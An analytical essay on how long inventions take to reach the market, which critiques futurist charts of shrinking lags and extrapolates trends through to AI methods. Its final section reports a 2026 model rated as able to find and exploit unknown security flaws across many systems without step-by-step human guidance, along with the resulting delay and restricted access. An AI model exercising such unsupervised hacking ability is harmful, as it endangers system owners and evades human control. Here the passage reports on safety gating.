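If the invention is the mRNA vaccine as a type of product, the 1993 mouse experiment is a reasonable first working demonstration, and the innovation lag is 27 years. If each vaccine is a separate invention, the lag for the COVID-19 vaccine is less than a year. The shorter lag applies to a new version of a technology that researchers had been developing for decades, much as 4G was a new version of the mobile network.

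The pandemic also removed several usual delays. Governments ordered doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, companies built production capacity during the trials, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Infections were so common that the trials could show a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months. Lags during emergencies, including the one for penicillin in the Second World War, are a poor guide to lags in ordinary times.

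The comparison with penicillin shows little sign of a trend in either direction. Penicillin reached American pharmacies 17 years after Fleming's observation, and the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 arrived 15 years after Karikó and Weissman's discovery. Measured from the first convincing experiments in animals, penicillin took five years and mRNA vaccines took 27.

A similar pattern appeared in 2025, when doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene-editing drug that their team had developed in about six months to correct his own rare mutation. The drug used mRNA to carry the instructions for the editing tool and relied on a method of changing single letters of DNA that chemists had introduced in 2016. It was made for one patient and was not for sale, so it has no innovation lag yet. But if regulators approve the method as a whole instead of each version separately, later patients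 with other mutations could get their drugs much sooner.

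## Charts of shrinking lags in futurist writing

Popular writing about accelerating technology has sometimes used measures other than lags. In *A Survey of Some Elements in American Technology*, Bacon (1964) measured the acceleration by how fast people could travel, how much physical power they controlled and how much they could destroy. The American writer Alvin Toffler also used travel speeds in *Future Shock* (1970), but he claimed as well that inventions were reaching the market, and then spreading, much sooner than before.

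### Toffler's two figures

Drawing on Lynn, Toffler wrote that the average time needed to turn a major scientific discovery into useful technology had fallen by "more than sixty percent" since the beginning of the century. This accurately reflects Lynn's figures, in which the total time fell from 37 years to 14, or by 62%. But Toffler left out the commission's caution about the small sample. He also concluded that new ideas were reaching the marketplace faster, although most of the decline Lynn found came before anyone had committed money to a product.

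Toffler names integrated circuits among Lynn's twenty innovations, but Jack Kilby built the first one in 1958, and the commission's footnote limits the sample to innovations whose commercial development began by 1950. Either Lynn counted earlier work on miniature circuits, or his last group included some very recent cases. Such cases would worsen the truncation of his development times, because a project from 1958 had only about seven years to reach the market before the commission reported.

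For contrast, Toffler lists long waits from earlier centuries. By his account, the typewriter took a century and a half to get from its first English patent, in 1714, to commercial sale, and a machine of 1836 that mowed, threshed and bagged grain had no marketed successor until the 1930s. Canning took a century to become important to the food industry. He measures these waits to different events. A London firm was selling canned food to the British navy by 1813, within a few years of Nicolas Appert's invention, and the Holt company was selling horse-drawn combines in California in the 1880s.

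If an idea from 1960 takes a century to reach the market, nobody will know until 2060, so Toffler couldn't have known whether such delays had become "almost unthinkable", as he thought.

His other figure came from Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who measured the time from an appliance's first sale to its peak production. The average was 34 years for appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, and eight years for those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television and the electric frying pan.

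Young's interval starts at introduction, so grouping appliances by introduction date makes it subject to right truncation. An appliance introduced in 1959 could have a span of at most 11 years by the time Toffler's book appeared. Suppose the true mean had stayed at 34 years, with an exponential distribution, and that firms introduced appliances at an even rate over 1939–59. Those that had peaked by 1970 would average about ten years, and those that had peaked by 1965 would average eight. Truncation could therefore explain nearly all of the fall, though it probably explains less because few appliances peak right after launch. However, if production of an appliance was still growing, its "peak" was only the latest year in the records.

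Toffler and Bacon explain the acceleration similarly. Each new machine can be combined with existing ones, so the number of possible inventions grows faster than the number of machines. This is a good reason to expect more inventions, but not to expect each one to reach the market sooner. Bacon's other explanations, such as faster communication and more scientific methods of invention, are more relevant to lags, but he doesn't measure them.

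### From photography to the transistor

One much-copied list gives photography a lag of 112 years, the telephone 56, radio 35, radar 15, television 12 and the transistor five. Its first printing is uncertain, but nobody could have compiled it before the early 1950s, because Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948.

The length of each interval suggests its starting point. Photography's 112 years fit a count from 1727, when Johann Schulze published his finding that light darkens silver salts, to 1839, when Louis Daguerre's process became public. The telephone's 56 years fit a count from Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery of electromagnetism in 1820 to Alexander Graham Bell's patent in 1876. The transistor's five years fit only if counted from a working transistor.

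The older inventions seem to be dated from a physical effect and the newest, the transistor, from a device. If the transistor were also dated from an effect, a fair choice would be 1874, when Ferdinand Braun reported that some crystals conduct electricity better in one direction than in the other. Its lag would then be 79 years, longer than the telephone's.

The textbook table of incubation intervals lists 32 years for radar and 56 for photography, from 1782 to 1838. If the much-copied list used those two figures, photography would take as long as the telephone, and radar almost as long as radio.

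The apparent trend vanishes if every lag runs roughly from the first working version to the first sale or regular use:

| Invention | Much-copied list | Textbook table | Working version to sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography | 112 | 56 | 13 |
| Telephone | 56 | not listed | 1 |
| Radio | 35 | not listed | 8 |
| Radar | 15 | 32 | 13 |
| Television | 12 | not listed | 12 |
| Transistor | 5 | not listed | 5 |

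In the last column, the lag for photography runs from Nicéphore Niépce's camera image of about 1826 to the sale of Daguerre's cameras in 1839. The telephone's lag of one year comes from Hannemyr (2003). *The Internet as Hyperbole* records that Bell demonstrated a working device in March 1876 and sold his first two telephones in April 1877. The figures for radio (as wireless telegraphy) and radar come from Enos, and the figure for television comes from PRC's chronology. Any of these dates is open to reasonable dispute, but no obvious alternative would restore a steady fall from 112 years to five.

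The textbook table deserves more attention than the famous list because it has 18 entries, including some that do not fit the pattern of shrinking lags. X-rays went from discovery to medical use in about a month in the winter of 1895–96, while the heart pacemaker took 32 years. The average lag still falls from 25 years for the nine earliest conceptions to 13 for the nine latest. If the entries are split by date of realisation instead, it falls from 24 years to 14.

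The lag falls under both groupings, which is better evidence than Klein's chemical table provides. But a good deal of the fall comes from photography, the only entry that starts before 1883. Without it, the difference when entries are grouped by date of realisation is about five years, roughly one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

*Time for a Change* cites a much larger collection, a 1975 analysis by Gerhard Mensch of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which the typical span from invention to innovation was about 15 to 40 years. This range doesn't show whether lags shortened, but three of the six lags on the much-copied list are clearly outside it, two above and one below, and a fourth (television's 12 years) is slightly below it. With hundreds of cases to choose from, a compiler could pick six whose lags shorten over time or six whose lags lengthen.

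### How long to reach a quarter of Americans

By the 1990s the best-known charts showed how long products took to spread among households. In *The Economy at Light Speed*, an essay in the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's annual report, Cox and Alm (1997) wrote that the car took 55 years to reach a quarter of the American population, the telephone 35 and television 26. The personal computer reached a quarter of households within 16 years of its introduction, and the mobile phone within 13.

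The two kinds of threshold can give very different results. If the car's 55 years are counted from Karl Benz's patent of 1886, they end in 1941, when Americans had roughly one car for every four or five people. But by 1920 they already had about eight million cars for 24 million households. Some of those cars belonged to businesses or to families with two, but the car probably still reached a quarter of households within about 34 years. Cox and Alm's figure for the telephone seems to count everyone in a home that had one. It implies a date of 1911, and Hannemyr's estimates, which count people that way, pass a quarter of the population around 1910.

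Two products did not fit the pattern of shrinking lags. Cox and Alm date the invention of the video cassette recorder to 1952 and the microwave oven to 1953, and write that a quarter of American homes had both by 1986. Those lags are 34 and 33 years, longer than television's 26. In a footnote, Cox and Alm instead count both lags from 1971, when the microchip arrived, and get 15 years. Their reason is sensible, since cheap chips did make both products affordable, but cheap components and mass production also helped the car, and they did not restart its count at the Model T.

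The futurist Ray Kurzweil published a similar chart, "mass use of inventions", in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It became widely known in 2014, when The Economist drew a version for the web's 25th anniversary. DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, reprinted it for the Pew Research Center and noted that the data came from the website of Kurzweil's book. The chart gives the years until a quarter of Americans used each technology. The last two columns below restart the clock when the American public could first buy the product or service:

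| Technology | Start on the chart | Years to a quarter | First sale or service | Years from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 | 1882 | 37 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1877 | 34 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920 | 8 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1939 | 13 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 1974 | 17 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 1983 | 13 |
| Web | 1991 | 7 | 1991 | 7 |

On the chart, each technology has a shorter lag than the one before it. When the lags are measured from the later starting dates, radio's is shorter than those of television, the personal computer and the mobile phone, and nearly as short as the web's. Only electricity and the telephone still look slow, and both needed a wire to every building.

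The chart's steady fall depends on counting the old technologies from invention and the newer ones from first sale. It counts television from John Logie Baird's demonstration in 1926, 13 years before Americans could buy sets for regular broadcasts. It counts the mobile phone from the start of commercial service in 1983, although engineers had made calls on a hand-held prototype in 1973. Counting from that prototype would give 23 years. For the web, DeSilver distinguishes Tim Berners-Lee's proposal of 1989, the working system of late 1990 and public availability in August 1991, but those dates are close enough that the choice makes little difference.

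Right truncation also affects the newest entries. Cox and Alm's essay appeared in March 1997, so a product introduced in 1983 could be listed as having reached a quarter of households only if it had done so within 14 years. The mobile phone, introduced that year, took 13 years.

### From discovery to living room

Lynn measured the time from discovery to first sale, Young from first sale to peak production, and Cox and Alm from invention until a product had spread to a quarter of the population. Toffler distinguished the intervals by dividing innovation into three stages: idea, application and diffusion. Readers can easily confuse the intervals when writers quote the figures without saying which interval they cover.

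Lynn's postwar total of 14 years starts at discovery and ends about where the mobile phone's 13 years on the household charts begin. The two figures therefore measure successive stages, although they look like neighbouring points on one line. A product with both lags would take 27 years to get from discovery to a quarter of homes.

Cox and Alm's essay also describes an imaginary family's life in 2020, and claims that every device in it would use the science and technology of 1997. Some of those devices became ordinary, including satellite navigation, video calls and voice-controlled assistants. The self-driving family car did not, although a consortium led by General Motors was already working on automated driving in 1997. The household charts include only products that people eventually bought in large numbers, so a shared tendency for new products to spread within 13 or 16 years can't explain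 why some of the devices became ordinary and the self-driving car did not.

### Fifty million users

Another set of figures spread in the late 1990s, according to which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television took 13 and the internet took four. Hannemyr collected several hundred instances of the claim and traced it to a graph in a May 1997 report on internet retailing by the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

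The US Department of Commerce turned the graph into the three numbers in April 1998, and changed the internet's starting date from 1994 to 1993. A report for the European Commission repeated the numbers without credit that October. In January 1999 a supplement to the Observer newspaper changed them to 37, 15 and just over three years, and applied the last to the web. A group of scientists then cited the Observer in claiming that these figures were worldwide. Others applied the original numbers to Asia.

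The graph understated radio use in the United States. It showed about 50 million users in 1960, or 28% of the population, while Hannemyr estimates 149 million for that year.

Hannemyr rebuilt the comparison from census data on American households. He started each technology when it settled into the form in which the public would use it:

| Years after start | Telephone (1878) | Radio (1920) | Television (1945) | Internet (1989) |
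|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 million | 17 million | 16 million | 6.1 million |
| 10 | 0.9 million | 56 million | 80 million | 79 million |

Radio, television and the internet each passed 50 million users within ten years, while the telephone took about 43. As a share of the population, the internet spread more slowly than radio or television, because there were more Americans by the 1990s.

He counted everyone in a connected household as a user. This probably overstates internet use relative to television, since a child or grandparent was more likely to watch the family's television than to use its modem. The internet also had a head start. It had about 400,000 American users in 1989, and roughly eight million subscribers to older online services gained access in 1994–95.

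His result depends on his starting dates, however. He starts television in 1945, although sets were on sale in 1939, before the war stopped production. Starting the internet in 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the web easy to use, would cut its time to reach 50 million from about eight years to about four. The internet would then be the fastest of the three by a factor of about two, whereas the popular version makes it nearly ten times as fast as radio.

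A 2004 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, cited Hannemyr's paper as proof that the internet had spread far faster than earlier media. Hannemyr points out that his paper had refuted that claim.

### Do households adopt new products faster?

Van den Bulte's 2000 study is a much better test than any of these charts. He estimated how steeply ownership rose for each of 31 electrical household durables sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. Because he measured how long a product took to go from one level of ownership to a higher one, he did not have to choose an invention date.

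He found that adoption sped up by about 2% a year. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual maximum, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9. But once he allowed for rising incomes, the business cycle and other changes, no separate trend remained.

Van den Bulte's result supports part of what Toffler, Cox and Alm claimed, since new appliances do spread faster if buyers are richer, whatever the reason. Cox and Alm also mention rising incomes and growing markets as incentives to innovate. But the result counts against the stronger idea that technology speeds up its own adoption.

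Products that reach wide ownership faster do not necessarily disappear from shops sooner. In *Are Product Life Cycles Really Getting Shorter?* (1994), the marketing scholar Barry Bayus found little evidence that products were doing so. Firms were launching more models, which can make turnover seem faster even if each model stays on sale as long as before.

Comparisons within one type of product also weaken the case for a general acceleration. High-definition television took about ten years to go from the fringes to the mainstream, as colour television had four decades earlier, according to Writing for Your Life's *Technological acceleration*. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* attributes the telephone's slow start to the wiring it needed and radio's rapid spread to its simplicity and lack of wires. Choosing the telephone to start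 a chart and a product that uses existing networks to end it therefore produces a fall in the lag.

### How independent are the lists?

Futurists can fairly say that their case doesn't rest on any one chart, since many lists point the same way. This agreement would be strong evidence if the lists were independent, because errors in independent lists should not all favour acceleration, but the lists are not independent.

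Some of these charts share the same numbers. Kurzweil's chart has the same values as Cox and Alm's essay for the telephone, television, the personal computer and the mobile phone, so at least four of its seven points are probably not new evidence. The Economist's chart and DeSilver's article add no new evidence. The biotechnology writer Carlson, in *Diffusion of New Technologies*, drew on a 1997 Forbes article called "The Silent Boom". That phrase also appears in Cox and Alm's essay, which suggests a common source. Carlson admits that there isn't enough data to say anything concrete about how lags are changing, then speculates that they are getting shorter. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, cites Toffler for the breakneck speed of change, and Toffler's evidence on the time before products reach the market is Lynn's twenty cases.

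Some lists have separate origins. Lynn and Young collected their own cases. The World Economic Forum (2018) published charts based on Our World in Data, a different source from Kurzweil's. They show mobile phones, social media and tablets spreading much faster than the telephone, which reached 80% of American households only in the 1960s. Together with cross-country estimates of adoption lags and Van den Bulte's results, these sources are strong evidence that many newer products spread faster than older ones once they were on sale.

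Far fewer sources show the wait before the first sale shrinking. They are Lynn's averages, the list from photography to the transistor, and a few tables like the textbook's. Their compilers worked backwards from successful inventions and had to choose a starting point for each, so separate lists could easily share the same bias. Gellman dated a far larger sample by a single rule and found little change among American manufacturers in the 1950s and 1960s, when Toffler thought the delay between idea and application was collapsing.

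## What the historical trend lines predict when extended

Even if the published averages are exactly right, they don't lead to a single prediction, because the prediction depends on which curve an analyst draws through them. The two sets worth extending are Lynn's, for the time from basic discovery to commercial introduction, and Agarwal and Gort's, for the time from commercial introduction to the entry of competitors. A convenient end point is 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

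### Three curves through Lynn's averages

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress printed Lynn's totals as 37 years for 1885–1919, 24 for 1920–44 and 14 for 1945–64. Extrapolating from these averages requires a date for each. The obvious choice is the midpoint of each period, which gives the middle of 1902, the middle of 1932 and the end of 1954. This is an assumption, since the innovations may have clustered near one end of a period.

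The total fell by 23 years over the 52.5 years between the first and last midpoints, or 0.44 years per year. At that rate, the remaining 14 years would disappear in another 32 years, so a straight line would reach zero at about the start of 1987.

The lag might instead fall by a constant percentage. Going from 37 to 14 in 52.5 years takes a fall of about 1.8% a year. The middle of 2022 is 67.5 years after the last midpoint, which gives:

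lag in 2022 = 14 × (14/37)^(67.5/52.5) = 4.0 years

Or the lag might fall towards a floor. If the floor is five years, only the part above five shrinks, from 32 years to nine:

lag in 2022 = 5 + 9 × (9/32)^(67.5/52.5) = 6.8 years

Lynn's postwar average for commercial development is five years, so this version roughly describes what would happen if incubation kept shrinking and development time stayed the same.

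| Model | 1932 (Lynn found 24) | 1976 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 23.9 | 4.6 | −15.6 |
| Constant percentage | 21.2 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| Floor of 5 years | 20.5 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Floor of 10 years | 19.1 | 11.8 | 10.3 |

Every curve is constructed to pass through the first and last averages, so only the middle average can test them. The percentage decline, which has a floor of zero, misses it by 2.8 years, and the curve with a five-year floor misses it by 3.5. If the middle group had nine innovations, and incubation times varied as much as an exponential distribution implies, the standard error of that average is about five years. The 0.7-year difference between the two misses is therefore too small to favor either curve, and even a curve with a ten-year floor misses by less than one standard error.

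The straight line fits best, but it is the only model in the table that gives an impossible value for 2022. The average lag fell by 1.4% a year between the first two averages and by 2.4% a year between the last two, so in 1966 there was no sign in Lynn's figures that lags were levelling off.

### Why the straight line had to fail

A straight trend line shortens the lag by the same amount each year, so it eventually falls below zero. This happens after 1987, and by 2022 firms would be selling products more than 15 years before the underlying discovery. But by Gross and colleagues' dates, the LCD television reached the market five years after its invention in 1988, and the LED light ten years after its invention in 1992.

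Extending Lynn's two stages separately gives an impossible result even sooner. Incubation fell from 30 years to nine, and a straight line takes it to zero in 1977. Development fell only from seven years to five and would not reach zero until 2086. The total reaches zero in 1987 only because 3.8 years of development are added to minus 3.8 years of incubation.

A forecast about sprinting failed in the same way. In 2004 A. J. Tatem and colleagues extended trends in sprint times and calculated that women might outrun men by the middle of the twenty-second century. Calling Bullshit's *Case Study* quotes Kenneth Rice's reply that, by the same analysis, someone would finish a sprint in less than zero seconds in about 2636. That date was more than 600 years away, whereas Lynn's averages reach zero only two decades after the commission published them.

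Straight lines also do badly in places where zero isn't the problem. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested forecasts on 1,001 series, mostly of sales and economic statistics, and compared a linear trend with a "damped" one whose yearly change keeps shrinking. At 18 periods ahead, damping cut the average error from 24.8% to 21.7%. Their forecast for m periods ahead is:

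forecast = current level + current trend × (φ + φ² + … + φ^m)

If φ is between zero and one, the forecast levels off. With Lynn's 14 years as the starting point and the straight line's yearly fall of 0.44 years, the forecast for 2022 is 10.1 years if φ is 0.90, 5.9 if it is 0.95 and 1.6 if it is 0.97. Small changes in φ therefore shift the forecast by several years, and three averages are far too few to estimate φ. The test is also only loosely relevant to lags. Its yearly forecasts went only six years ahead, and damping hardly changed the average error in a smaller sample of yearly series, most of which had strong trends.

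### Percentages and floors

A constant percentage decline never reaches zero because each year removes a share of what remains. At Lynn's rate the lag halves about every 37 years, so it would be two years in about 2060 and one year in about 2097. Hyndman (2014), in *Forecasting within limits*, recommends working with logarithms whenever a forecast has to stay positive, and a constant percentage decline is a straight line on that scale. But a forecast can stay positive without being sensible. The same curve gives a lag of one day in about 2416, which would require a firm to develop, test and start selling a new drug within a day.

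Hyndman also describes a transformation that keeps forecasts between two limits, but the analyst has to choose the limits. Forecasters of technical performance face the same problem with upper limits. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of ways to extend trends, covers both exponential growth and curves that flatten towards an upper limit. For the lag, the equivalent is a minimum length. Because there are only three averages, the best basis for choosing that minimum is the work firms have to do before a first sale.

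Before an invention goes on sale, someone has to test it, arrange its production, obtain any necessary approval and find a use that people will pay for. American pesticides registered in 1974–75 took an average of 97 months from discovery to registration, including 42 months for the registration process. If firms had halved the other 55 months, the total would have fallen by 28%. A second halving would have cut the new total by 20%, and a third would have cut that by 12%. The lag could not have fallen below 42 months unless regulators had worked faster or started earlier.

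Starting one step before the previous one has finished can save a lot of time, as it did for the COVID-19 vaccines. The shortest possible time is therefore the length of the longest sequence of steps that must each wait for the one before, rather than the sum of all the steps. It will differ between products, because a new drug needs trials, while a computer program may need neither a factory nor a licence. Finding a use has no obvious minimum time, because some inventors start from a known need.

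The floor may also change. Lynn's five years of development is an average, so some projects must have taken less, and better tools could lower it. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that new technologies were taking less time to reach market, partly because designers had replaced clay models with digital ones that can take only hours to make. The witness thought that turning a scientific principle into a technology still took longer. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the development stage, which barely changed in Lynn's sample, may have shortened since. Stricter safety rules would lengthen it.

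If both of Lynn's stages kept falling at their own percentage rates, incubation would take 1.9 years in 2022 and development 3.2, for a total of just over five years. Extending the combined figure at a single percentage rate gave four years. That estimate is lower because it doesn't account for the slower-falling stage making up a growing share of the total.

### Extending the competitor-entry interval

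We can use the same arithmetic to extend Agarwal and Gort's averages, which fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years for 1967–86. But their interval starts where Lynn's ends, so we can't use the result to check or correct a forecast of the innovation lag.

Using 1900 and the end of 1976 as the endpoints, the interval between a pioneer's introduction of a product and competitors' entry fell by about 0.39 years per year. A straight line extended at that rate reaches zero in 1985, which is within the period when the interval averaged 3.4 years. For products introduced in 1986, the interval would be negative, meaning that competitors entered before the pioneer.

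A constant decline of about 2.9% a year gives an interval of 0.9 years for 2022. If the interval can't fall below one year, perhaps because rivals need some time to learn about a product and set up production, the prediction is 1.5 years. Two averages aren't enough to tell which curve is better, because both curves pass through them exactly.

The forecast's margin of error is wide even without a floor. If each of the two groups had five products and the intervals followed an exponential distribution, an 80% range for the 2022 average runs from about four months to 2.3 years. This range accounts only for chance in which products were sampled. Correcting the 3.4 figure for right truncation would also raise the forecast.

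### How two slow cases change the forecast

Suppose Lynn's postwar group had five innovations, and one or two with the average lag of 14 years had taken 30 years instead. A 30-year lag would not have been remarkable, since the average for Lynn's first period was longer.

| Postwar cases with a 30-year lag | Postwar average | Straight line reaches zero | Constant percentage, 2022 | Floor of 5 years, 2022 |
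|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 1987 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| One | 17.2 | 2000 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Two | 20.4 | 2019 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

Using two different cases would more than double the percentage forecast and move the zero date by over 30 years. The extrapolation magnifies any error in the last average because that average is both the starting point and one of the two averages used to calculate the rate of decline. If the last average were 10% higher, the percentage forecast for 2022 would be 24% higher.

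The choice of midpoint matters less, but it still affects the forecasts. If Lynn sorted his innovations by when development began, the postwar group actually covers 1945–50, and its midpoint is the start of 1948. The straight line then reaches zero in 1975, and the forecasts for 2022 drop to 2.9 years with a percentage decline and 6.1 years with a five-year floor.

### What an honest range would look like

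Forecasters of technology costs have a good method for stating their uncertainty. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. They used early cost records for 53 technologies to forecast later costs, compared the forecasts with the actual costs, and derived a formula for how the spread of the errors grows as forecasts look further ahead.

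The method needs a longer record than Lynn's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses a version in which the expected squared error includes the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the length of the past record used to fit the trend. The factor is 1.12 when m is 20 and 2 when m is 5. It is infinite when m is 3, so the formula gives no usable margin of error for a series of three averages. Costs are also easier to forecast, because a record of solar panel prices follows one technology from year to year, while Lynn's three averages describe three different sets of innovations.

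A rough calculation gives the percentage forecast of four years an 80% range of about 1.5 to 11 years. It assumes six innovations in Lynn's first group and five in the last, exponentially distributed incubation periods, and no error in the development times. The range allows for chance in the two averages but takes the percentage model as correct.

The upper end of the forecast should be higher, because lags may have stopped falling after the war. Gellman's series for American manufacturers hardly changed between 1953 and 1973. If Lynn's total had also stopped falling, it would still be 14 years. His averages therefore support a forecast of about 1.5 to 14 years for the mean time from discovery to commercial introduction in 2022. Four and seven years are reasonable central guesses, depending on whether one assumes the lag has a floor. The innovation lag should be shorter, since it starts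 at invention rather than discovery.

That wide range is for the average lag, and individual products would vary more. If the true mean were seven years and individual lags followed an exponential distribution, one product in ten would reach the market within nine months and another would take more than 16 years.

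## How long AI methods have taken to reach products

Six well-known AI methods took between two and 31 years to go from first paper to first product. The table shows the number of calendar years from the paper that first showed each method working, and also from an earlier and a later piece of research that could also be considered the invention.

| Method | Product | Lag in years | From an earlier start | From a later start |
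|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | BERT in Google Search, 2019 | 2 | 5 (2014) | 1 (2018) |
| Transformer, 2017 | GPT-3 interface, 2020 | 3 | 6 (2014) | 2 (2018) |
| Transformer, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 | 8 (2014) | 4 (2018) |
| Diffusion models, 2015 | Image generators, 2022 | 7 | 11 (2011) | 2 (2020) |
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 5 | 11 (2011) | 3 (2019) |
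| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | o1, 2024 | 2 | 7 (2017) | 1 (2023) |
| Long short-term memory, 1997 | Google voice search, 2015 | 18 | 24 (1991) | 9 (2006) |
| Neural-network driving, 1989 | Waymo's paid driverless rides, 2020 | 31 | 34 (1986) | 8 (2012) |

The six lags average 10.8 years, counting only the transformer's first product. Using the earlier start dates raises the average to 15.3 years, and using the later ones lowers it to 4.0.

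### What each lag covers

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, which relates each word in a passage to the others through a mechanism called attention. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already added attention to a translation network in 2014. In 2018 researchers began training transformers on large amounts of general text before adapting them to particular tasks. One of these was BERT, which Google started using to interpret search queries in October 2019. A code-completion tool called Deep TabNine had already used a transformer that July. OpenAI later let developers send text to its GPT-3 model and get a reply. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, five years after the transformer paper, but it was free. Counting to its first paid subscriptions, in February 2023, gives six years.

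Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a picture by training on pictures to which researchers have gradually added noise. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015, building on earlier work that included Pascal Vincent's 2011 paper on learning by removing noise. The first models produced crude pictures, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel produced sharp ones in 2020. By the summer of 2022, OpenAI and Midjourney were selling access to image generators.

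In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of the programs' behavior they preferred. Other researchers had tried learning from preferences by 2011, and OpenAI applied the 2017 method to language models in 2019. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, became the default in OpenAI's interface in January 2022. But OpenAI's later index of its models describes the early commercial versions as trained to copy answers that people had rated highly. The first model it lists as trained by reinforcement learning on human comparisons is from November 2022. Counting from 2017, the lag is five years whichever 2022 model is used.

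Chain-of-thought prompting means giving a language model worked examples so that it writes out its own steps before answering. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try it the day Wei and colleagues published it in January 2022, so by that measure its lag was zero. The lag in the table runs until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length. Ling and colleagues had already trained networks in 2017 to write out the steps of algebra problems, and OpenAI published a method for checking each step in 2023.

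Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described in 1997, can retain information over long sequences such as speech. In his 1991 thesis, Hochreiter had analysed why earlier networks lost this information. In 2006 Graves and colleagues found a way to train LSTM networks on speech without labelling every instant of a recording, and Google adopted the networks for voice search in 2015.

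Driving has the longest lag and the weakest link between method and product. Dean Pomerleau's network at Carnegie Mellon University, published in 1989, steered a van using camera images. It was trained with backpropagation, a method that became popular in 1986. Waymo's cars also use laser sensors and detailed maps, and they depend on the image-recognition networks that followed a breakthrough in 2012. Waymo had paying passengers in 2018, with a safety driver on board, which would make the lag 29 years from Pomerleau's network. Tesla's 2024 driver-assistance software is closer to his design because a neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands. Counting to that release gives 35 years, though drivers still had to supervise the software.

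### Have AI lags shrunk?

The two methods from before 2000 took an average of 24.5 years to reach products, and the four from 2015 onwards took an average of 4.0. Right truncation could account for all of this difference. As of 2026, the longest lag that could have been observed is 11 years for diffusion models and four years for chain-of-thought prompting. In the exponential model, if the true mean were still 24.5 years, methods of these ages that had already reached products would have an average lag of 3.9 years.

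A constant mean lag of 24.5 years would also imply that at least about two thirds of the comparable methods from 2015–22 still have no product. That seems high, but it is hard to rule out because nobody listed promising methods at the time. Methods published in 2024 provide almost no evidence, because none of them can yet have a lag of more than two years.

Several methods that once attracted a lot of attention don't seem to have reached any major product. Examples are deep Boltzmann machines (2009), an early way of learning the structure of data in several layers; neural Turing machines (2014), which attach a readable and writable memory to a network; and capsule networks (2017), which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. By 2026 these three had gone a combined 38 years without a product. The four successful recent methods took 16 years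 in total, an average wait of 4.0 years. Adding the 38 years and still dividing by the four arrivals raises the average to 13.5. The higher figure isn't reliable either, because the three failures are hand-picked and the transformer may have made some of them permanently unnecessary.

Sorting the methods by product date avoids truncation, and the average lag still falls, from 17 years for the three that reached products by 2020 to 4.7 years for the three that did so later. Without the driving case, the earlier average is only ten years. Some older methods also reached products quickly. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs published a network for reading handwritten postcodes in 1989, and banks were using its successor to read cheques by 1996, a lag of seven years, the same as for diffusion models.

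The mix of products has changed as well. A driverless car has to carry people safely through traffic, whereas the recent methods mostly produce text and pictures, which companies can deliver through existing websites. If the next important methods are for robots or medicine, the lags since 2015 may not be a reliable basis for predicting how long those methods will take to reach products.

Secrecy also biases the measured lag downward. If a company reveals a method only when it launches the product, the measured lag is zero, even if its staff had a working version a year earlier. OpenAI, for example, announced o1 without fully describing how it had trained the model. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school-level maths problems, and later linked the project to the research behind o1. Laboratories publish less than they did in 2017,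 so this bias has probably grown.

The recent lags of two to seven years are close to the central guesses of four and seven years for 2022 based on Lynn's averages, but neither set of figures is good enough for the agreement to mean much.

### From a finished model to its release

A company may wait months to release a finished model. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023.

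The delays of 2026 had more to do with what the models could do unsupervised. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next flagship model. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

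OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the August warning. According to its launch announcement, the model went first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced security features. The testers included the US government and other organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI declined to name them. The most advanced security features do not yet have a public release date.

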